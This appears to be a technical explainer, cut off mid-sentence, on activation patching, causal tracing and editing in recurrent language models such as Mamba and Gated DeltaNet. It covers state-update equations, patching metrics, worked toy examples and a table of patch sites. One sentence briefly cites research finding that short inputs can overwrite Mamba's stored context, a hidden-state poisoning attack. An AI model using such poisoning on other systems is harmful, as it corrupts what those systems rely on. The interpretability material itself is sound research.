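# Activation patching, causal tracing and editing in recurrent language models

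## What a recurrent language model carries forward, and what patching tests

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, so it has to carry information from earlier positions to the position where it makes the prediction. A transformer does this by keeping a separate record for every past token, while a recurrent language model such as Mamba keeps a single fixed-size array of numbers per layer and updates it at each token.

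Interpretability researchers developed most of their methods on transformers. Activation patching replaces chosen internal values while a model runs and measures how the answer changes. Causal tracing repeats this at every layer and position to map where the model carries a fact. Rank-one editing changes a single weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. All three methods work without attention, but what their results mean depends on where a model stores information, which differs between recurrent models and transformers.

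### A cache that grows and a state that doesn't

At each token, an attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache, which grows by one entry per token. When a later token arrives, the layer compares that token's query, a third vector, with every stored key and sums the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Gu and Dao (2023), who introduced the Mamba architecture, point out that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress its context at all. A recurrent layer compresses its context into a state. At each token, it multiplies the old state by a decay, adds a term computed from the current token, and discards the token itself.

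Much of the patching work uses Mamba-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each layer has 5,120 channels with 16 state numbers per channel, according to Danielle and Paulo's introduction to the architecture on the forum LessWrong, so one layer's recurrent state holds 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 numbers. Gu and Dao fix the block's expansion factor at 2, so the residual stream (the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output) is half as wide as the layer's 5,120 channels, at 2,560 numbers. An attention layer of width 2,560, with full-sized keys and values, stores 5,120 numbers per token, so its cache becomes larger than the Mamba state at the seventeenth token.

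For patching, the layout of the state matters more than its size. In a transformer, an experimenter can replace the key and value at the word "Jordan" and leave every other entry unchanged. A recurrent state has no separate entry for that word, because by the end of the sentence the contributions of all the tokens have been added together in the same 81,920 numbers.

### Inside a Mamba-1 block

A Mamba-1 model is a stack of identical blocks, with no attention layers and no MLPs (the position-by-position networks that alternate with attention in a transformer). Write $r_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$. In Mamba-2.8b each block does the following:

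1. It normalizes $r_t$ and multiplies it by two weight matrices, each of which gives 5,120 numbers, one per channel. The first set goes down the recurrent path and the second goes to the output gate.
2. On the recurrent path, a short convolution replaces each channel's value with a weighted sum of that channel's values at the current token and the few tokens before it. (The filter spans four tokens in mamba-370m, a smaller model whose code Danielle and Paulo walk through.)
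3. A fixed nonlinear function, SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, acts on every channel. The result is $x_t$, the input to the recurrence.
4. The selective state update adds a contribution from $x_t$ to the recurrent state and computes an output $y_t$ from the new state.
5. The output gate multiplies $y_t$, channel by channel, by the SiLU of the second set of numbers from step 1.
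6. The output projection maps the 5,120 products back to 2,560.
7. The block adds that vector to $r_t$, and the next block starts from the sum.

Only steps 2 and 4 move information from one position to another. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) builds several experiments on this fact. The gate in step 5 scales the output at its own position and doesn't change the state, unlike the gates in older recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which control what the network remembers. The convolution carries a little information forward. A model that generates text one token at a time has to store the last few inputs to the convolution along with the recurrent state, so a layer passes on slightly more than that state.

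The notation in this literature is easy to misread. The letter $h$ usually stands for the recurrent state, but *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) uses it for the residual stream, which it calls the hidden state. The paper writes $s$ for the output of the recurrence (the $y_t$ of step 4).

### The state update and the step size

Each channel runs its own small recurrence. For one channel,

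$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ and $y_t$ are single numbers and $h_t$ is a list of 16. $A_t$ holds 16 decay factors, one for each number in the state. $B_t x_t$ is the write, which is what this token adds to the state. $C_t$ holds the 16 weights the layer uses to read the state. The current input also goes directly to the output, scaled by a learned constant $D$.

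The subscripts on $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the main novelty of Mamba. In earlier models of this family the three were constants, and the same decay applied to every token whatever it was. Mamba computes them from the current token, which is what "selective" means. In the form that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso give, with $\mathbf{x}_t$ for all 5,120 channels at once,

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(w_\Delta \cdot \mathbf{x}_t + b_\Delta), \qquad A_t = \exp(-\Delta_t\, e^{A_{\log}}), \qquad B_t = \Delta_t\, W_B \mathbf{x}_t, \qquad C_t = W_C \mathbf{x}_t.$$

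$\Delta_t$ is the step size. The softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, keeps it positive, which keeps every decay factor between 0 and 1 and stops the state from growing without bound. The step size appears in both the decay and the write, so it controls both how much of the old state is kept at each token and how strongly that token enters the state. A large step size erases the old state and writes the current input strongly, while a step size near zero leaves the state almost unchanged.

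Gu and Dao initialize the step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1 and, by default, the 16 decay rates $e^{A_{\log}}$ at the integers from 1 to 16. At a step size of 0.001, the slowest-decaying state number keeps 99.9% of its value per token and about 90% after a hundred tokens. At 0.1, it keeps 90% per token and the fastest keeps only 20%. A single token with a step size of 3 would leave 5% of even the slowest one. Training changes all of these values, but how long a channel retains anything still depends on the tokens that come afterwards.

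In the simplest case (one state number, decay rate 1, a fixed $B$ of 1), Gu and Dao show that the recurrence reduces to the classical gate $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, where $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so the weights on the old state and the new input sum to 1. The working model instead uses $\Delta_t W_B \mathbf{x}_t$ for the write, which approximates a more complicated expression in the theory. At a step size of 0.1, the approximate write weight is 0.1 and the exact one is 0.095, but at a step size of 3 they are 3 and 0.95, and the approximate weight keeps growing with the step size. Patching the step size therefore changes both the decay and the write, but not in a fixed proportion.

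The step size differs from channel to channel, but all channels share the vector $W_B \mathbf{x}_t$. Each token therefore adds a rank-one matrix to the layer's state of 81,920 numbers. This matrix is the outer product of a column of 5,120 numbers (each channel's input times its step size) and the 16 numbers of $W_B \mathbf{x}_t$, written as a row.

### Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the Mamba-2 paper, simplify the decay. They group channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128, and give each head one decay factor per token where Mamba-1 has 16 for every channel. All the channels of a head thus share one step size, and they remember and forget together. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, write the update for one head as

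$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t.$$

The state $S$ is now a matrix, with a row for each channel in the head. Using names from attention, the key $k_t$ corresponds to $B$, the query $q_t$ corresponds to $C$, and the value $v_t$ is the input scaled by the step size. At each token, the model stores a value under a key. Reading the state with a query returns a sum of all the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

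According to *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), Mamba-2 also changes the block around the recurrence. It computes the decay, the input, $B$ and $C$ in parallel, and adds a normalization layer before the output projection. Because of the parallel computation, an experimenter can patch $x_t$ in Mamba-2 without changing the step size, $B$ or $C$. In Mamba-1 all three are computed from $x_t$, so replacing it replaces them too.

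Neither version of Mamba can remove one particular item from its state. It can only let everything in a head (or, in Mamba-1, a channel) fade. Gated DeltaNet, the architecture that Yang and colleagues propose, adds a targeted erasure:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top.$$

The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is whatever the state currently returns for the key $k_t$. The bracket subtracts a fraction $\beta_t$ of it before the new value goes in. Since the layer scales its keys to length one, multiplying both sides by $k_t$ gives

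$$S_t k_t = \alpha_t(1-\beta_t)\,S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t.$$

At $\beta_t = 1$ the new value replaces the old one, and at $\beta_t = 0$ the token writes nothing. For a key orthogonal to $k_t$, the value read from the state changes only by the decay $\alpha_t$. In Mamba, the amount a token adds does not depend on what the state already contains. In Gated DeltaNet, the added term $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ doesn't either, but the erased part depends on the state's contents, so the same token with the same key can change two different states by different amounts.

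Yang and colleagues tested how much the extra term helps, using models of 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The models had to recall one item hidden in a long stretch of repetitive filler. At 1,000 tokens, Mamba-2 scored 99.2% and Gated DeltaNet 98.4%. At 4,000 tokens, still within the training length, Mamba-2 fell to 65.4% and Gated DeltaNet to 91.4%. The difference was much smaller on retrieval from real documents, where Mamba-2 averaged 29.8, Gated DeltaNet 30.6, and a transformer trained the same way 37.0. A hybrid that combined recurrent layers with attention over a limited window did best in that comparison, at 40.1.

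Hybrids have since become common. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, for example, have three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026, *dQwen3.5*). The two smaller models examined in that paper each have 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers, while the 4B and 9B models each have 24 and 8. Such a model carries its context in both recurrent states and a KV cache, and a patch to one leaves the other in place.

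The update rules keep changing. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, replace the single $\beta_t$ with separate gates for erasing and writing. In the Mamba-3 update, which they set beside their own, the state receives a term from the previous token along with one from the current token, so "what this token adds" arrives over two steps. (They also write the state matrix transposed, with keys along the rows. Code that follows one paper's equations will index the other's state wrongly.)

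### Activation patching on one example

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the method with a three-run experiment on a sports prompt. Given "Michael Jordan professionally played", the model should continue with "basketball", or with "soccer" if Pelé's name replaces Jordan's.

In the clean run, the model processes the Jordan prompt and the experimenter saves its internal values. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Pelé prompt. In the patched run, the model processes the Pelé prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the value at one place (say, the residual stream at the subject's last token after block 20) with the value saved there in the Jordan run. The later computation then runs as normal. If the answer shifts back towards basketball, the saved value carried information that separates Jordan from Pelé, and the rest of the model used it.

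To put a number on the swing, Sharma and colleagues use the indirect effect. Let $p$, $p^*$ and $p^*_{\text{patch}}$ be the probabilities of "basketball" in the clean, corrupted and patched runs. Then

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p^*_{\text{patch}} - p^*}{p - p^*}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean answer completely. With made-up probabilities of 0.80 clean, 0.02 corrupted and 0.41 patched, the indirect effect is 0.39/0.78, or one half.

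The other common measure works on logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, take the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, $\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{basketball}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{soccer})$, and scale it the same way:

$$\text{normalized LD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

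The two measures can give very different results for the same patch. Suppose the model splits all its probability between the two sports, with a logit difference of 4 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run, and a patch moves it from −5 to −2. The normalized logit difference is 3/9, a third of the way back to the clean run. But the probability of basketball rises only from 0.7% to 12%, against 98% in the clean run, so the indirect effect is 0.11. The gap arises because a given change in logit difference changes the probability much less when one answer is far ahead than when the two are nearly level.

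Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that suppress the right answer. In a corrupted run, the right answer's probability is often already near zero, so it has little room to fall. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds that a component that raises both answers' logits equally leaves their difference unchanged but can still raise the right answer's probability. The case for the logit difference looks strong, and Sharma and colleagues measured probability, so their small effects deserve more caution than their large ones.

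### What the corrupted prompt decides

Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. Jordan and Pelé are both famous athletes and both prompts ask for a sport, so any part of the model that represents "the answer is a sport" has much the same values in both runs. Patching that part changes little, even though it may be essential to the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat this as an advantage, since the experimenter can choose which property to vary and hold the rest fixed, but it also makes it easy to misread a null result as evidence that a part doesn't matter.

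The original causal tracing experiments on transformers added random noise to the subject's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar subject of the same token length, on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When they restored MLP values at the subject's last token, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but with swapped subjects the peak was hardly noticeable. Across their settings, the noise peaks were two to five times higher. They suspect that noise puts the model in conditions that did not occur in training, though they call their evidence for this tentative and don't claim that the noise results are illusory. Sharma and colleagues followed their advice and swapped subjects, so their Mamba maps differ from older transformer maps made with noise in both corruption method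 and architecture.

### Two directions, two different tests

The Jordan experiment puts clean values into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether the clean values are sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse experiment, called noising or resample ablation, puts values from the Pelé run into the Jordan run and checks whether the model still answers "basketball". It tests whether the original values were necessary.

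Denoising and noising can identify different components. Suppose that two components, A and B, must both carry "Jordan" for the model to answer basketball. Restoring only one of them in the Pelé run doesn't produce that answer, because the other still has Pelé's values, so denoising misses both. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the answer. Now suppose that either component is enough by itself. Denoising finds both, because restoring either one brings basketball back, but noising misses them, because the other component still supplies the answer when only one is corrupted. Transformers contain this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of an effect that the experimenters had removed, which made the original component look less than a third as important as it was.

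The two main Mamba studies patched in opposite directions. Sharma and colleagues restored clean values in a corrupted run, while Ensign and Garriga-Alonso inserted corrupted values into a clean run. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plot one minus the normalized logit difference, so 1 on their charts means the model behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt. Bright spots in their paper mark places that were necessary for the answer, whereas those in Sharma and colleagues' paper mark places that were enough to restore it.

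Denoising has another limitation, which recurrence makes worse. A value restored at layer 20 already reflects clean computation in all the layers below it, so it can recover the correct answer even if the decisive step happened at layer 12. In a recurrent model, the state at a given token also contains whatever that layer wrote at earlier tokens and has not yet lost to decay. Restoring the whole state after "played" therefore brings back the contribution from "Jordan", even if "played" added nothing useful.

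## How a change to the state reaches every later position

The update equation determines how much of "Jordan" such a patch restores and where the restored information goes next. With $u_t = B_t x_t$ denoting the write, the equation is $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + u_t$.

### One layer, then the layers above it

Suppose an experimenter runs the model on some prompt, overwrites one layer's state just after token $s$, and lets the run continue. Let $D_s$ be the new state minus the old one. At the next token the layer multiplies its state by $A_{s+1}$ and adds $u_{s+1}$. It computes both from its own input, which comes from the layers below, and the patch hasn't changed those. The write is therefore the same with and without the patch and cancels in the subtraction, which leaves $D_{s+1} = A_{s+1} D_s$. Repeating the step gives

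$$D_t = A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\, D_s .$$

The decays in this product come from the run that receives the patch. Within the layer, the effect is exactly linear, so a patch twice as large changes every later state twice as much.

In Mamba-1 each decay factor has the form $e^{-a\Delta}$, where $a$ is the decay rate of that state number, so the product is $e^{-a(\Delta_{s+1}+\cdots+\Delta_t)}$. For a given decay rate, the product depends only on the sum of the step sizes. After forty tokens with a step size of 0.01 each, 67% of the difference remains at a decay rate of 1, and 0.2% at a rate of 16.

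At position $s$ and every later position where $D$ is nonzero, the layer reads the difference out as $C_t D_t$, multiplies it by an output gate that is also unchanged by the patch, and adds the projected result to the residual stream. The next layer computes its step sizes, $B$ and $C$ from this altered input, so its decays and writes change too, and the simple product no longer describes what happens there. A few layers higher, the edit to one array at one token has changed what many layers keep and write from that token onward. An experimenter has to run the model to find the size of that change, because the algebra doesn't give it.

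### What a state patch contains

Now let $D_t$ be the difference between the clean and the corrupted state in two ordinary runs, with a star for the corrupted one. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$D_t = A^*_t D_{t-1} + (A_t - A^*_t)\,h_{t-1} + (u_t - u^*_t).$$

Restoring the clean state at $t$ adds all three terms to the corrupted run. The last term is the difference between what token $t$ writes to the state in the two runs. The middle term arises because the two runs keep different fractions of the old state at token $t$, and its size depends on the whole clean history $h_{t-1}$. The first term, $A^*_t D_{t-1}$, comes from a difference that was already in the state before token $t$ arrived, so it does not originate with that token.

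*Lost in State Space* (2026) describes the state at any position as the result of processing every preceding token. If the experimenter replaces the state at position $t$ with the one from the clean run, the layer therefore continues as though it had processed the clean prompt up to $t$.

The first exception is the short convolution's store of recent inputs. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), which moves states from one model to another, copies the last three of these inputs along with the state matrix. If an experimenter patches only the matrix, the convolution still mixes inputs from the corrupted run into the next three tokens. The second exception is the states of the other layers, which were built from the corrupted prompt. A state patch at layer 20 can score well below 1 even if the state after "Jordan" carries the answer, because other layers carry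 part of it.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer's state is a single number with a decay of 0.5 at every token in both runs, and the last state represents the answer. The clean run writes 1, 2 and 1, so its states are 1, 2.5 and 2.25. The corrupted run writes 3, 2 and 1, so its states are 3, 3.5 and 2.75.

Only token 1 differs between the two runs. If the experimenter restores the clean state at position 1, the run continues 1, 2.5, 2.25 and ends where the clean run does. Restoring 2.5 at position 2 also leads to 2.25, and restoring 2.25 at position 3 trivially gives the same result. All three state patches repair the answer completely. On a map of layers and positions, they would form a solid band from the changed token to the end of the prompt, like the one Ensign and Garriga-Alonso observed in mamba-370m. A reader used to transformer maps might mistake this band for three separate places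 that matter.

A write patch isolates the effect of a single write by replacing only $u_s$ and keeping the earlier contents of the state. Patching position 1 changes the write from 3 to 1 and restores the correct answer. Patching position 2 or 3 has no effect because both runs write the same value there.

The band also doesn't show how the gap between the runs decays. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1 to 0.5 along the prompt, but the state patch scores 1 throughout because its effect is divided by the gap left at the end. A row of high state-patch scores is therefore not evidence that the layer has kept most of the original difference.

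If the corrupted writes are instead 3, 0, 1, two tokens differ from the clean run. The corrupted states become 3, 1.5 and 1.75, and the last is 0.5 below the clean 2.25. The table gives the score of each patch for both corrupted prompts, where a score of 0 means the corrupted answer and 1 means the clean one.

| Clean value restored | Corrupted writes 3, 2, 1 | Corrupted writes 3, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
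| Write at position 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Write at position 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Write at position 3 | 0 | 0 |
| State at position 1 | 1 | −1 |
| State at position 2 | 1 | 1 |
| State at position 3 | 1 | 1 |

The scores of −1 for token 1 and 2 for token 2 are correct, because the two tokens' errors partly cancel in the corrupted run. Token 1 writes 2 too much, which raises the last state by 0.5 after two decays. Token 2 writes 2 too little, which lowers it by 1 after one decay, so the last state ends up 0.5 below its clean value. Repairing only token 1 removes the offsetting error and lowers the last state to 1.25, further from the clean value. Repairing only token 2 raises it to 2.75, above the clean value. Each score is the repair's effect divided by the net gap, so it can be negative or greater than 1, though the two scores still sum to 1. Clipping scores to the range from 0 to 1 before plotting would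 hide the cancellation.

Transformers can also produce such scores when contributions cancel. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note that their normalized logit difference can fall outside the range. This can also happen because they divide by the absolute size of the gap, so that a patch doesn't score higher for making a wrong answer worse. On a prompt where the clean run favors the right answer less than the corrupted run does, even the unpatched clean run scores −1, and a few such prompts lower the average over the dataset.

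In both columns the state scores are running totals of the write scores: −1, then −1 + 2, then 1 + 0. This holds whenever the two runs have the same decays and the answer depends linearly on the last state. An experimenter with only state patches can then estimate each token's write score by subtracting the previous state score from that token's state score. In a real model the estimate is approximate, and it fails badly when the decays differ.

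To see the failure, let both runs write 1, 2, 1, and let token 2 have a decay of 0.5 in the clean run but 0.1 in the corrupted one. The corrupted states are 1, 2.1 and 2.05. All the write patches score 0, because no write differs. The state patch scores 0 at position 1 and 1 at positions 2 and 3. Here the missing information came from token 1 and was lost at token 2, which is the middle term of the formula for $D_t$. Subtracting neighboring state scores would credit token 2 with a write it never made. (In Mamba a changed decay normally comes with a changed write. The example separates them to show that a write patch by itself misses part of what a token does to the state.)

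### What limits the spread

Within a Mamba layer, only decay can remove a difference between the patched and unpatched states, because later writes add the same amount to both. A large later write can still reduce the effect of a fixed difference in Mamba-2, which normalizes its output before the projection, so the difference makes up a smaller share of that output.

Channels vary greatly in how long they retain information. *LongMamba* (2025) finds some "global" channels whose receptive field, the stretch of earlier tokens that still affects them, covers everything within the training length. At 16,000 tokens, well beyond that length, even these channels lose the beginning of the input, because the product of decays approaches zero as the sequence grows. *DeciMamba* (2024) reports the same failure in Mamba-130m, where information from the first tokens doesn't reach the last ones once the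 input is longer than those in training. A null result from patching the start of a very long prompt may therefore show only that the layer no longer holds that part of the prompt. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) finds that even short inputs can overwrite much of the context Mamba has stored.

Gated DeltaNet can also remove a difference selectively. Subtracting its update with and without a patch cancels the new value and leaves

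$$D_t = \alpha_t D_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right), \qquad D_t k_t = \alpha_t(1-\beta_t)\,D_{t-1}k_t .$$

The part of $D$ stored under the current key shrinks by the factor $1-\beta_t$ as well as by the decay. With $\alpha_t = 0.95$ and $\beta_t = 0.9$, 9.5% of that part remains after the token, compared with 95% of any part stored under an orthogonal key. Suppose a program sets a variable to 3 and later to 5, and the layer uses the same key both times. A patch that changes the 3 will have an effect up to the second assignment and very little after it. In Mamba, the state would hold both values, with the older one weaker. If the two keys overlap but are not equal, the second write erases only part of the difference. For example, if their cosine is 0.6 and $\beta_t = 1$, a read under the original key still returns 64% of the difference, before decay.

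Gated DeltaNet-2 makes the dependence clearer because it separates the erase and write gates. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' update, the write gate cancels when one state is subtracted from the other, so only the decay and the erase gate determine how much of a difference survives. They also support a variant in which the erase gate can go up to 2. When the gate has the same value above 1 in every channel and the key has length one, the update reverses the sign of the part of the difference under that key, so a patch that favors one answer before that token could favor the other afterwards.

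### Patching the residual stream instead

Many experiments replace the residual stream at a position rather than the state. This looks more local, since the vector belongs to one token. But the layer computes the step size, $B$, $C$ and the output gate from that vector, along with the input to the recurrence. Let $\hat A_s$ and $\hat u_s$ be the decay and write that result from the restored vector. Just after token $s$, the layer's state has changed by

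$$(\hat A_s - A^*_s)\,h^*_{s-1} + (\hat u_s - u^*_s).$$

The change depends on $h^*_{s-1}$, the state the corrupted run had built up through position $s-1$. Restoring one token's residual stream therefore changes how much of the earlier context the state retains after that token.

The example with unequal decays shows how this affects a result. With the same writes in both runs, restoring the residual stream at token 2 brings its decay back from 0.1 to 0.5 and scores 1. The patch succeeds by letting more of token 1 through, so the score doesn't show that token 2 contains the missing fact. If token 1 also differs, so that the corrupted run writes 3, 2, 1 with the decay of 0.1 at token 2, the last corrupted state is 2.15, only 0.1 below the clean one. Restoring token 2 now keeps more of the wrong first write, which raises the last state to 2.75 and gives a score of 6. Small gaps inflate these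 scores, which is a good reason to check the unnormalized gap before averaging.

The short convolution spreads the patch further. If the filter spans four tokens, the restored vector is also an input at the next three positions, so it changes what they write to the state and how much the state decays there, within the same layer. In mamba-370m, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the weight on the most distant token was always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code, so the convolution carries the patch only to the next two positions. The filter at position $s$ still takes in earlier vectors from the corrupted run, so restoring the residual stream at $s$ doesn't quite restore the clean step size there.

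### The comparison with attention

A patch in a transformer also spreads to later positions, and its effect depends on depth as well as position. If someone changes the residual stream at one token, every attention layer above computes a new key and value for that token, which any later position can read. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measured this in conversations where a model had already given a yes-or-no answer. The experimenters added a vector at the first answer token that turned a "No" into a "Yes", and recorded how much of the full effect on the model's next answer this reproduced. The share was 1 at the embedding and fell as they patched deeper layers, because later positions had by then read the answer from that token.

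The recurrence also has a form that looks like attention. Unrolling the update, as *Sequential Token Merging* (2025) does, writes the state as a sum of past writes, each multiplied by all the decays since. The output, leaving out the direct term $Dx_t$, is then

$$y_t = \sum_{j\le t} C_t\,(A_t \cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j x_j ,$$

a weighted combination of all past inputs, as *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) points out for Mamba-2. So a link from token $j$ to token $t$ exists in Mamba as well, and an experimenter can calculate its contribution.

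An attention layer keeps a separate value for each source and a separate weight for each pair of source and reader, so an experimenter can stop position $t$ from reading position $j$ without changing any other position's access to $j$. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) replaces attention weights and value vectors independently, to distinguish how much the model uses a token from what that token contributes. The isolation isn't perfect, because the weights at each position are normalized to sum to 1, and removing a link either raises the others or leaves the total below 1.

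In Mamba, the weight of a link between two positions includes the decay of every token in between, so changing the step size at one token alters all the links that pass over it. Anything removed from the shared state is missing for every later position. Cutting a single link is still possible, but the experimenter has to compute its contribution from the saved decays, $B$ and $C$, and subtract it from the output at the later position $t$.

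Patching the state at position $t$ corresponds to replacing every key and value from the first token up to $t$ in one attention layer of a transformer. Few people would do that at each position in turn and interpret the results as showing where the model stores a fact, and state patches in Mamba should be interpreted with the same caution.

### Measuring how long an input counts

Control theory has a name for the question of how far inputs can move a system's state: controllability. Its standard measure for a system with constant coefficients is the controllability Gramian, which *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) describes as how much energy from the input can reach each part of the state over time. For one state number with decay $A$ and input weight $B$, an input from $n$ steps ago now contributes $A^n B$ per unit. Squaring and summing over all past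 steps gives

$$B^2(1 + A^2 + A^4 + \cdots) = \frac{B^2}{1-A^2},$$

the form that *X-VMamba* (2025) uses to score regions of an image. With $B = 1$, a decay of 0.5 gives 1.33 and a decay of 0.99 gives about 50.

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, apply a related measure, the Influence Score, to three Mamba language models. The score takes the effect of the input at $s$ on each output from $s$ to the end of the text, holding the gates fixed, and adds up the sizes of these effects. In the notation used here, the effect on the output at $t$ is $C_t (A_t \cdots A_{s+1}) B_s$. The paper's product stops one token earlier, which anyone reusing the formula should check.

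Mabrok and Zafari report that the score rises steeply with depth. The final third of the layers scores 11.4 times as high as the first third in mamba-130m, 6.7 times in mamba-2.8b, and 6.3 times in a model of the same size trained on the filtered SlimPajama dataset. Prompts with the critical information at the end score higher than prompts with it at the start (282 against 254 in the SlimPajama model). They advise users to put important instructions last. Tokens in the prompt score higher than tokens the model generates, with late-to-early ratios between 0.75 and 0.97.

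These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The score sums over all later outputs, so early tokens get more terms, and part of the prompt tokens' advantage comes from the formula. The sum made sense in the vision models it was designed for, because they average their outputs over the whole image before classifying. In a language model that answers at the last token, only that token's term matters directly. The comparison of front and back positions uses differently worded prompts and averages the score over all their tokens, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the critical text's position. Scores are also hard to compare across layers, because each depends on the scale of its own layer's $B$ and $C$, and the gate and the output projection can rescale the result afterwards.

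The published algorithm has further problems as a way to predict the effect of a patch. It takes absolute values throughout, so contributions can never cancel as they do in the example with writes 3, 0, 1. It also uses $B$ before the step size has multiplied it. For a token with a large step size, the score therefore counts the erasure of other tokens' contributions but not the token's own stronger write. And because the score is a sum of effects, it doesn't give a duration in tokens. *DeciMamba* comes closer to a duration with its "Mamba Mean Distance", which measures how far back, on average, a layer's used inputs lie, much as others measure attention distance in transformers.

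*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence by reading the state directly with a Jacobian lens. The lens takes the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to a layer's state, averages it over 1,000 text passages, and uses the average to translate the state into vocabulary tokens. One version of the derivative includes the path through the same layer's later states, which is the propagation derived above, while another includes only the path through the output at the current token.

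They gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five tokens in any layer, averaged over the last quarter of the list. With the full derivative, the count was 7.5 for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2. Leaving out the path through later states hardly changed Mamba-1's count, which was 7.8. The number of layers examined mattered much more. Wang and Reid had earlier found 0.3 words when they examined only some of Mamba-1's layers. For the transformer Pythia-2.8b, read through its residual stream, the count was 2.1. But a transformer stores earlier words in its KV cache, which they didn't read, so this comparison is weak evidence of which architecture remembers more.

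One of their examples shows why an experimenter might patch the state when a concept doesn't appear in the residual stream. Mamba-2 processed a prompt asking which country borders the state where the Space Needle stands. In block 28, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token, although the prompt never mentions the city. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer examined while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the final token. In a question about the emerald birthstone, however, "May" never entered the state lens's top 100, even though the model correctly answered 5.

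## Choosing what to patch and carrying it out

When a lens finds "Seattle" in the recurrent state, researchers still have to intervene to test whether the model uses it there. A Mamba block has about a dozen places to intervene. They differ in whether a change at one token can reach later tokens within the same layer, and in how many things the change affects at once.

### The sites in block order

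The table lists sites in the order a block computes them. "Directly" means through the patched layer's own convolution or state, so a site marked "none" can still affect later positions through the layers above.

| Site at position $t$ | Later positions it reaches directly | Question it answers | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | All, in this layer and every layer above | Does the answer depend on what the model has computed at this token so far? | The work of all lower layers; the token's own content and its effect on older context |
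| One layer's input | All, in this layer only | Does this layer use this token? | The recurrent path and the output gate |
| Input projection, recurrent half | The next few through the convolution, all through the state | Does this layer use what the token sends down the recurrent path? | This token's write and its neighbors' writes; writes and decays |
| One convolution tap | All, through the state | Which nearby token supplies the value that enters the state here? | Write and decay; the taps also interact in the SiLU |
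| Input to the state update, $x_t$ | All | Does what enters the recurrence here matter? | In Mamba-1, the write, the decay and the read-out; in Mamba-2, the write and the direct term $Dx_t$ |
| Step size, $\Delta_t$ | All | Does it matter how much the layer keeps and writes here? | Loss of old context and strength of the new write |
| $B_t$ | All | Does it matter in which direction the layer stores this token? | All the channels that share it |
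| $C_t$ | None | Does it matter how the layer reads its state here? | All the channels that share it |
| Recurrent state, $h_t$ | All | Does anything this layer has kept from the first $t$ tokens matter? | Every token up to $t$ |
| Recurrent output, $y_t$ | None | Does what the layer reads out here matter? | The state's contents, $C_t$ and the direct term |
| Output gate | None | Does the scaling of the read-out matter? | The gate and the output it multiplies: where $y_t$ is near zero, no gate value has an effect |
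| Block output | None | Does what this layer adds to the residual stream here matter? | The recurrent output and the gate |

The write patch has no row because the write is a product of three quantities (the step size, $B_t$ before the step size scales it, and $x_t$), and code seldom exposes that product as a separate patch site. An experimenter can still patch the write by saving all three quantities in both runs, computing the write for each run, and adding the difference to the state at $t$. Unlike a patch to $x_t$ in Mamba-1, this does not change the decay.

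The first two rows are easy to mix up in code. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso hook a layer's input at the residual stream itself, before normalization, so overwriting the value there would change the input of every later layer as well. To patch a single layer, they clone the vector and change only the copy. They also patch single connections between layers. The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, so they can replace only what layer $j$ receives from layer $i$:

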